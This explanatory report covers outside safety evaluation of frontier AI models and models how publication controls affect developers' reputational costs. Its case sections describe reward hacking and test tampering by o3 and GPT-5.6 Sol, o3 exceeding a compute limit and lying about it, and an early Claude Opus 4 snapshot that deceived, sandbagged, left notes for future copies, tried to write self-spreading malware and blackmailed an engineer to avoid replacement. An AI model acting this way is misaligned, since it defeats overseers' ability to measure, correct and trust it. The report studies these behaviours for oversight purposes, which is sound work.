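# Reputational exposure when outside evaluators publish unflattering findings on frontier AI models

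## Who tests frontier models and how their findings become public

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers, a handful of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run their own safety tests before releasing a model. Since 2023 some of them have also let outside organisations do part of the testing. These outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or planning laboratory work on viruses, and for bad conduct, such as cheating on a task or lying about it. Permission to test a model before its public release is called pre-deployment access.

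Evaluators sometimes produce adverse findings, meaning results or judgements that make a developer or its model look worse than the developer would like. Several have reached the press, but developers still invite outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company does so because outsiders can check its safety claims, catch what its own staff miss, and give the public more reason to trust the results.

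Outside testing in the United States depends on goodwill. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (September 2026), Curi reported that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and that it was still unclear who would become the accepted outside testers.

### The evaluators and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023. Donors fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a great deal of free model access from them. METR's *Updates* page for August 2026 lists about $71 million in pledges over six months.

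Apollo Research became known for its tests for deception. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The common description of it as a nonprofit is therefore out of date. Apollo cited growing market demand for its evaluations and set up a separate team to build safety products.

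Other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in testing for biological risks, and contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluate AI systems for paying clients. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, and says that compensation does not depend on the results. Some assessors, including METR, decline the money.

Governments also test frontier models, Britain through its AI Security Institute and the United States through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both are publicly funded and were originally called AI Safety Institutes. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, asked OpenAI who had tested its models before release, OpenAI named both government bodies, along with METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs.

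Academics make up the rest of the field, and part of their funding comes indirectly from the industry. Leading developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents.

The field is small, and people move between the evaluators and the companies they test. Curi found White House officials and AI executives who thought the established groups were too close to those companies, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raised doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

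### Reward hacking and scheming

Two terms come up again and again in the findings that have embarrassed developers.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case involving OpenAI's o3. METR asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation very fast. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to check against, and o3 wrote code that found that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scorer needed to time the program accurately, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

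METR admits that the name is a little misleading, because the model gets no reward during an evaluation. METR thinks the model learned in training that such tricks earn reward, and kept using them in evaluations.

Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of a goal its developers or users did not intend, including by deceiving them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers the tracks. To an onlooker, this trader seems as law-abiding as an honest one and better at the job. A more everyday example is a model telling its user that it has finished a piece of work when it has not. OpenAI classes this as a simple form of deception, though whether it should be called scheming is debatable. In its tests with Apollo, OpenAI counted "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant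 information, as a proxy for scheming.

Scheming differs from reward hacking in that the model hides what it is doing, which makes the behaviour harder to find and to rule out afterwards. A model can reward hack openly, and the models METR tested in 2025 generally spelled out their tricks.

### One test from start to finish

In June 2026, METR (2026) published the results of a pre-deployment test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. The report is a good example because it also describes the terms of the test.

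The work took place under what METR described as a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the evaluator to reveal what the developer shares in confidence. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers may use their work for research and academic publication, but only after submitting it to OpenAI for written approval. The excerpts define confidential information broadly, covering unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester created by using them. One excerpt also covers the terms of the agreement.

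Even within METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which developer owns it and when the tests will run, according to the policy METR (2026) described in February. They refer to the model by a codename.

OpenAI then gave METR access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, lacked the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI gives evaluators this kind of access because some deception may show up only in that text. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for its coding-agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

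METR tried to measure Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time, but Sol kept cheating. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software.

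The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be of much use. METR endorsed none of these figures. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

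Before METR could post these findings, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material and intellectual property, and that METR did not change its conclusions or soften its wording as a result. But METR also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

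METR based its reassuring judgement partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the favorable findings were probably at least as easy to block under that right as the unfavorable ones.

The results of outside testing on Sol were published in more than one place. METR posted its summary on its website on June 26. SecureBio separately published its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, in which the model beat every earlier one on three of four tests of biological knowledge. The railfree version also found a way past some of the screening systems meant to catch dangerous DNA orders, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Many outside findings appear there, often summarized in the developer's words.

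Press coverage followed METR's account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the record rate of cheating and added that Sol had then tried to hide it.

### Other routes, and findings that stay private

Outside evaluators sometimes review a developer's experiments instead of testing a model themselves. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it ran expensive experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It asked outsiders to criticise the experiments because few could have afforded to repeat them. OpenAI then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had not adopted the others.

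A developer that invites an outside review, and even shares confidential documents for it, can still receive an adverse finding in public. Anthropic has asked METR to review its written safety arguments, including a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic shared non-public material for that review, which METR (2026) published in May 2026. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

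A third arrangement covers whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve, though they saw a draft a week before the planned publication date. A company could withdraw without public notice until it had cleared its information for use.

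NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the newest format, a pilot in which staff from four outside organisations become "embedded assessors" at OpenAI and publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Safety researchers told NPR that the access was much narrower than the company had promised.

Some findings may never become public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves a good deal to OpenAI's judgement. If the developer omits a result from the card and also withholds approval for the evaluator's own report, the NDA keeps the result private. The codenames and confidential contracts would make this hard for outsiders to notice. It may be rare, but outsiders can't say how often it happens. Any estimate of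 how much outside testing harms developers' reputations therefore has to start from an incomplete sample of published findings.

### Testing with and without an invitation

Once a model is on sale or free to download, anyone can test it without the developer's permission and publish the results without showing the developer a draft.

METR evaluates models both with and without the developer's involvement, and labels its reports accordingly. It lists fifteen reports, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are labeled "Partnership", and all of these concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three labeled "No company involvement" are all from the first half of 2025 and concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Because METR lists no report on an American developer's model that it produced without the company's involvement, the list is not evidence of how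 OpenAI or Anthropic would fare in one.

Testers invited by the developer see more than uninvited ones. They may get the raw chain of thought, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and the developer's account of internal incidents, and they get access early enough for their results to affect the release. In exchange, they accept an NDA and any review that comes with it. Uninvited testers have only a customer's access and start after launch, but they have no contractual obligations to the developer.

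The distinction between the two becomes less clear once a model is released. METR says it can freely publish the parts of its Sol evaluation that depended only on information that is now public. OpenAI's contract excerpts support this, since they define a non-public model by its status on the proposed publication date. Testers who had signed no agreement would probably have discovered cheating as conspicuous as Sol's after release anyway. But if the railfree version is never sold, what evaluators learn from it stays confidential unless OpenAI approves publication, though one contract excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

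A developer that turns testers away therefore still faces scrutiny, but later and from people it has no agreement with. A developer that invites testers reveals more about the model and itself, but gains some influence over what they publish and when. Does inviting testers still put its reputation at risk if it has that influence?

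## How a finding turns into a cost, and which part each control changes

An adverse finding costs a developer something only after a chain of events. A test has to turn it up, someone has to publish it in a form that readers recognise, and the readers have to think less of the developer. The developer can't know beforehand how any of this will go. When it decides whether to let testers in, what matters is the expected cost, meaning the average loss over many such decisions:

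expected cost = p × d × L

Here p is the chance that testing yields an adverse finding, d is the chance that such a finding then reaches the public in recognisable form, and L is the loss to the developer if it does. We specify "recognisable" because a vague disclosure can go unnoticed. If METR's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned only that some scores needed adjusting, the cheating would technically have been public, but hardly anyone would have noticed. L includes lost customers, closer attention from regulators and any other harm that follows. The formula works with any value of L, but estimating its size in past episodes requires evidence.

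This cost must be weighed against B, the benefit a developer gets from publicly allowing tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a well-designed system of disclosure and verification helps developers as well as the public, and that outside evaluation is valuable partly because the evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to the company. A developer gains by inviting testers when B exceeds p × d × L.

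### When an invitation to testers shows care

B exists because outsiders can't see how careful a developer is. A careless company can say it takes safety seriously as easily as a careful one can. A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because anyone without that quality would lose too much by doing it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as costly signals, because backing out would bring political, reputational or financial harm. But the threat of that harm is weak evidence of care if a careless company can go through with the test as easily as a careful one.

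*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the condition for employers who can't tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In its example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one 1. Education doesn't make either more productive, but y units of it cost an able worker y/2 and a less able one y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, and less able workers get none if 2 − y* is less than 1. Both hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then infer ability from education without error. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

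With outside testing, the difference in cost comes from p. A careless developer's models have more wrong with them, so testers are more likely to find something. Testing separates careful developers from careless ones if it pays the first and not the second:

p(careful) × d × L < B < p(careless) × d × L

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 40 and L is 100, in any unit, and that p is 0.2 for a careful developer and 0.8 for a careless one. Each developer's net gain from inviting testers is B minus its expected cost.

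| Chance of recognisable publication (d) | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 8 |

If every adverse finding comes out, only the careful developer takes part, so outsiders can conclude that a company that invites testers is careful. If only 40% come out (d = 0.4), both developers gain from taking part, so both do, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart by whether they invite testers. The careless developer breaks even at d = B/(0.8L) = 0.5. The evaluators may be just as skilled and find just as much below that threshold as above it.

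The cost can also be too high. With d at 1 and L above 200, even the careful developer would lose by inviting testers, so neither kind would invite them and outsiders would again learn nothing. This is probably the best argument for giving developers some say over publication, because without it the careful ones might not take part either.

### What happens to the benefit when everyone takes part

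B is what a company gains when outsiders think it is careful. So far B has stayed at 40 whatever careless companies do, but it will fall once outsiders notice that those companies invite testers too, because an invitation will then be weaker evidence of care.

Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that outsiders treat nonparticipants as careless and reward participants in proportion to the share of them who are careful. B is then 40 if only careful developers take part and 20 if everyone does. At d = 0.4, a careless developer's expected cost is 32, so careless developers join until B falls to 32, which happens when a quarter of them have joined. Four in five participants are still careful at that point, so taking part remains a sign of care, but a weaker one. At d = 0.25, the expected cost is 20 and all the careless developers join.

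Careful developers lose from this too. Their net gain falls from 30 at d = 0.5 to 24 at d = 0.4 and 15 at d = 0.25. On these assumptions, a careful developer does best with the most control over publication at which careless ones still stay out. Similarly, in Spence's job market model, able applicants do best with the lowest educational requirement that still deters the less able.

All this assumes that outsiders know roughly what d is. They may have to guess, because the contract terms can be confidential. If they overestimate d, they will keep rewarding invitations that no longer show much.

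Spence also describes a case where everyone gets the education and employers learn nothing from it, but nobody dares to skip it because employers would assume the worst of anyone who did. Outside testing could likewise become routine for every developer, so that the public couldn't use it to tell which ones are careful.

### What review, framing, timing and redaction change

Review before publication lowers d. A developer with a legal right to block a conclusion, like the one OpenAI held over parts of METR's Sol report, can keep it from being published, while one that can only ask for wording changes may still get a finding softened until readers miss it. Even an unused power lowers the developer's expected cost, because the developer has to consider what it could do about bad results when deciding whether to invite testers.

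Framing and timing lower L but leave the finding public. If a result first appears in the developer's own system card, the developer can present it alongside more reassuring results and explain what it has done about the problem. Agreeing on a publication date gives the developer a chance to prepare a fix, so that readers learn of the fault and the remedy together. The two parts of the formula are not fully separate, because a gentle enough paraphrase also lowers d.

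Because d and L are multiplied, two mild controls can together bring in a careless developer when neither would alone. In the example with B fixed at 40, that developer stays out as long as d × L is above 50. Alone, review that cuts d to 0.8 lowers the product to 80, and framing that cuts L to 60 lowers it to 60. Using both lowers it to 48, and the careless developer joins for a net gain of 1.6.

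The developer has no reason to care whether d or L falls, but the public does, because people lose information when d falls. When L falls, they can still read the finding and make up their own minds, unless the framing misleads them.

Some controls might even strengthen the signal. Suppose agreed timing cuts L to 60 for a developer that has a fix ready by the publication date and leaves it at 100 for one that doesn't. If careful developers have fixes ready and careless ones don't, a careful developer's net gain at d = 1 rises from 20 to 28, while a careless one still loses 40.

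Removing trade secrets that have no bearing on the conclusions changes neither d nor L. Readers can understand that Sol cheated on METR's tests without knowing how OpenAI trained it. But outsiders can see at most that something is missing, so they can't check whether the developer removed a trade secret or a conclusion.

### What audiences make of silence

Blocking a finding would not help a developer if outsiders assumed the worst whenever they heard nothing. Two papers from 1981 give reasons for outsiders to assume this.

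Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. A buyer who sees an unlabeled box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples in it would have earned more by saying so. Likewise, if the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has disclosed, so the seller might as well disclose everything.

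Grossman applies similar reasoning to quality that buyers can't check directly. Buyers can't easily verify how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and bad cars break down more often. A seller who offers less than a full warranty therefore gives buyers a reason to suspect the car. Outside testing is a little like a warranty, which is full if evaluators can publish freely and has an exclusion in the small print if the developer can block findings.

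Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a long system card may be in a similar position.

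If audiences reasoned this way about AI developers, a developer that blocked a finding would suffer the loss anyway. But audiences would first have to know that there was something to report. Milgrom's buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information. Milgrom suggested a way to model a buyer who can't, but didn't explore it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out one of Dye's answers. Some managers have no news and can't prove that they have none. Investors can't tell these managers from those hiding bad news, so they value a silent manager's firm somewhere between what it would be worth in each case. A manager with bad news therefore gets a higher valuation by staying silent than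 by disclosing it.

Managers can hide bad news by staying silent even when there is only a small chance that they have no news to report. Suppose a firm's possible values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If there is a one in ten chance that the manager has no news, the equation in Smith's lecture implies that managers who do have news will keep quiet about any value below about 24. If the chance is one in two, they will keep quiet about any value below about 41.

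When no findings from outside testing are published, there are many possible innocent explanations. The evaluator may have found nothing alarming, may never have tested that model, or may still be writing. Codenames and NDAs make these explanations hard to rule out. A developer that announces in advance who is testing which model loses some of them, because everyone then knows that results exist.

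Even then, developers can still use confidentiality as an excuse for silence. Smith's lecture also covers a case from the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, in which everyone knows the firm has news but disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors. If values are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, firms stay silent about anything below 20. Smith mentions that companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the American securities regulator. A legitimate right to remove trade secrets therefore makes silence look more innocent, even when the developer never abuses that right.

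The same uncertainty means that a careful developer gets less credit for good results, because it could have blocked bad ones. In the invented example, half of all developers are careful and everyone takes part. If all adverse findings come out, a company with none against it has an 80 percent chance of being careful. At d = 0.4 that chance is under 58 percent, not much better than the 50 percent an outsider would have guessed without any testing.

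Real audiences may be even less suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player decided whether to disclose information to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback.

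Hollywood offers a case from outside the laboratory, because studios usually show films to critics before release but occasionally withhold one. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Critics eventually rated the 163 withheld films about 32 percentile points below the others, yet the withheld films earned 20 to 30 percent more at the box office than comparable films reviewed in advance. An earlier analysis, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), also found signs that fans of the withheld films were disappointed, which is consistent with their having overestimated the films' quality. The link between withholding and revenue may not be causal, since studios choose which films to withhold. The share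 of films withheld rose from about 6 percent in the first six years to about 18 percent in the last four, and the 2013 paper suggests that studios may have been learning how audiences behave.

People who follow AI safety closely are probably harder to fool than filmgoers. They see the same developers release one model after another, and METR sometimes tells them what a developer had the right to block. Customers and the wider public have less information, and the business L depends on them too.

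### What the formula leaves out

Spence and Grossman both left out repeated dealings. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and Grossman assumed that the seller had no long-term relationship with buyers. But the big AI developers often release new models, and they deal with the same few evaluators, regulators and large customers each time. If a developer blocked a finding and this became known, outsiders would have more reason to be suspicious the next time it stayed silent. Repetition can also help the developer, because an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a motive to judge the current one leniently, whatever the contract allows.

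The formula also leaves out the benefit of candour. Managers often disclose bad news, more often than the theories of silence can explain. Smith's lecture suggests several reasons, including that a manager may want a reputation for being forthcoming. If AI developers can earn such a reputation, L should be smaller when a developer publishes a finding itself than when the finding leaks, and it might even be negative for a minor flaw.

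B also excludes the value of finding a flaw in time to fix it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), pre-deployment tests by the British and American government institutes identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. A developer benefits from such a test even if nobody outside hears of it. Careless developers have more flaws to find, so they may benefit most. This is good for safety, but it makes inviting outside evaluators weaker evidence that a developer is careful.

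The chance of an adverse finding, p, may not depend closely on how careful the developer is. Testers who can read a model's raw chain of thought will catch deception that others miss, so a developer that gives testers more access may raise its own p. If p were 0.5 for careful and careless developers alike, no rule about publication could distinguish between them.

The formula also attributes the whole loss to the invitation, although some findings would come out after release anyway. If uninvited testers had a 50% chance of finding and publishing whatever the invited ones found, an invitation at d = 1 would add only half as much risk. The careless developer's extra expected cost would drop from 80 to 40, and the developer would break even on the invitation with no control over what the testers published.

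## Published findings of cheating and deception in models tested before release

Outside testers reported cheating or deception in OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Newer models have surpassed the first two, and OpenAI no longer runs o3 in production, but their cases show how such findings come about. How well a finding applies to the released model depends on which version the testers had and how artificial their tests were.

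### METR on OpenAI's o3

METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves during training.

METR came across the cheating during tests meant mainly to measure what the models could do. It estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. That was better than any other public model at the time and exceeded METR's own projections.

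OpenAI (2025) summarized METR's results in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published on April 16. According to this summary, METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts, though the rate varied by task. On one task, o3 had to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run.

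METR published its own account in June, with separate results for two collections of tasks. HCAST consists of software tasks, many of which a model either passes or fails. RE-Bench consists of AI research problems on which a model can keep improving its score. METR found o3 reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried it in every run. An average over all attempts largely hides these differences, because it depends on how many attempts came from each collection.

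METR suggested several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different software.

The way METR looked for cheating could also explain some of the gap. On RE-Bench, it picked out suspiciously high scores, and once it had found cheating in a family of tasks, staff read every run in that family. This turned up many failed attempts that METR would have missed from the scores alone. HCAST scores have a ceiling, so a score gained by cheating doesn't stand out. METR instead had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag suspicious HCAST runs, and staff read only those. METR compared the two methods on runs from an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitoring model alone found two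 more, and the search for high scores alone found one. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but METR concluded that it might have significantly undercounted.

METR may also have overcounted reward hacking in places. On one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored where it could access them and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably instilled the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

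Most of o3's other tricks were less ambiguous. In one case it changed how the computer compared results so that any answer matched the correct one. In another it replaced the program that graded its work with one that always gave full marks.

METR also tested whether o3 would stop cheating when told to. It took a task on which o3 often cheated, added different instructions to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR thought o3 could probably tell that this scenario was contrived, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

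METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.

The percentages come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version and took all its published examples from it. The finding therefore applied to the product OpenAI sold. The percentages don't show how often o3 would cheat on a customer's ordinary work, because METR's tasks had automatic scoring that a model could exploit. METR called the cheating it had seen fairly benign, if annoying, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It had noticed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and thought the problem was general. It had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than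 earlier models, but hadn't measured this.

Apollo tested o3 before release too, using scenarios that gave the model a goal and strongly nudged it to pursue that goal. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 for scheming but still sometimes deceived people. In one test, the model had a limit of 100 computing credits, which was too few for its task, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model claimed to have stayed within the original limit and gave a made-up explanation for its success. In another test, o3 promised not to use a particular tool and then used it. Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

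METR was unhappy with how little time it had. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch story, quotes METR as saying it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software. METR expected that the models would have performed better if it had put more effort into testing them. It also wrote that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk. Because time was short, the ability scores look like minimums. The count of cheating may also be a minimum, since staff had to confirm suspected cases by reading the runs.

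In the system card, OpenAI didn't dispute the findings and wrote that they drew attention to the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. METR had seen no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not have been visible there. OpenAI described the deceptions in Apollo's tests as relatively harmless but thought everyday users should know that the models' statements and actions could differ.

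METR wrote a classifier, a prompt that has a model judge how likely a piece of reasoning is to involve reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 others chosen at random. The flagged reasoning contained plans to reward hack that closely matched what o3 had written openly.

### Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4

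In the spring of 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, saved partway through training, for its willingness and ability to sabotage. Anthropic published the results that May in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which quotes Apollo's summary at length.

Apollo largely reused methods from its earlier research on scheming. It put the model in invented situations where deceiving its supervisors would help it reach a goal. Apollo gave the model this goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and most of these prompts included an instruction to pursue the goal "at any cost".

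The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It was also more proactive about undermining its developers than earlier models, and sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading malware. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned from the scenario that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

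Apollo thought the attempts to undermine the developers would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. It was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were. But it schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." The summary gives comparisons but no percentages, so readers can't tell how often the snapshot schemed or deceived.

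Anthropic replied that Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations. It thought most of the behaviour came from a fault in the snapshot, which deferred far too readily to harmful system prompts. In Anthropic's own tests, early versions tried to buy drugs and stolen identities when given a system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

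Fortune reported that restoring the missing data had largely fixed the problem. According to the system card, though, Anthropic didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to its training to deal with the problem.

Anthropic also objected that the tests were artificial. None used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made it hard to judge how much risk the model would pose in real use. These are fair reasons to doubt that the snapshot would have deceived ordinary customers at a similar rate. But they don't explain why it did so much worse than earlier models in similar tests, and Anthropic itself called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

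Apollo's alarming finding concerned an early version of Opus 4 that Anthropic never released to customers. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, but believed, mainly from similar scenarios in its own testing, that it would behave roughly like other models already on the market. The public therefore had Anthropic's reassuring judgement of the released model but no result from Apollo to compare it with.

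Some of Anthropic's evidence that it had fixed the model's excessive obedience is fairly strong. In one test, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. The early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. The test is less direct evidence about scheming, which Anthropic had only partly traced to excessive obedience.

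Models can also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. An automated check of 414 simulated conversations with the final Opus 4 flagged five in which the model seemed to suspect a test, about as many as for two earlier Claude models. The check could only detect suspicions that the model expressed.

The press reported Apollo's advice together with a more lurid result that Anthropic had found itself. In an invented scenario, Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* made clear that Apollo had tested an early version, and quoted Jan Leike, who headed Anthropic's safety work, as saying "we ended up in a really good spot" after the fixes. Leike added that such behaviour justified thorough safety testing.

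### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

The most recent of the three findings applies most directly to a released product. METR had both the final checkpoint of Sol and the railfree version, and it gave Sol software tasks without inventing a conflict or urging it to win at any cost.

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model on METR's setup, but METR's summary omitted the rate, so it can't be compared with the figures for o3. The count included exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that a task had ruled out. METR cautioned that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how much a model cheats.

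The cheating disrupted the main measurement, Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR based the estimate on over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

An invented example shows why the scoring of cheats matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If the cheats count as failures, it succeeds 30% of the time and its horizon must be below 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be above 16 hours. Leaving them out gives three successes in six attempts, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours but on less data.

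METR's three estimates for Sol follow the same pattern.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes about those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol couldn't have solved the tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat |
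| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None published | Sol could have solved all the tasks honestly |

None of these assumptions is safe. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved, because cheating is quicker, or on one it could not have solved. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate depends on extrapolating to task lengths that nobody tested, because the success rate of a model that still passes more than half of the longest tasks never falls to half within the tests. METR said that 270 hours was well outside the range in which it trusts its tasks.

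It didn't consider the 11.3-hour figure robust either, although it came from its standard method. Estimates based on the same behaviour on the same tasks differed by a factor of more than 20, and the choice between them depended on what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated.

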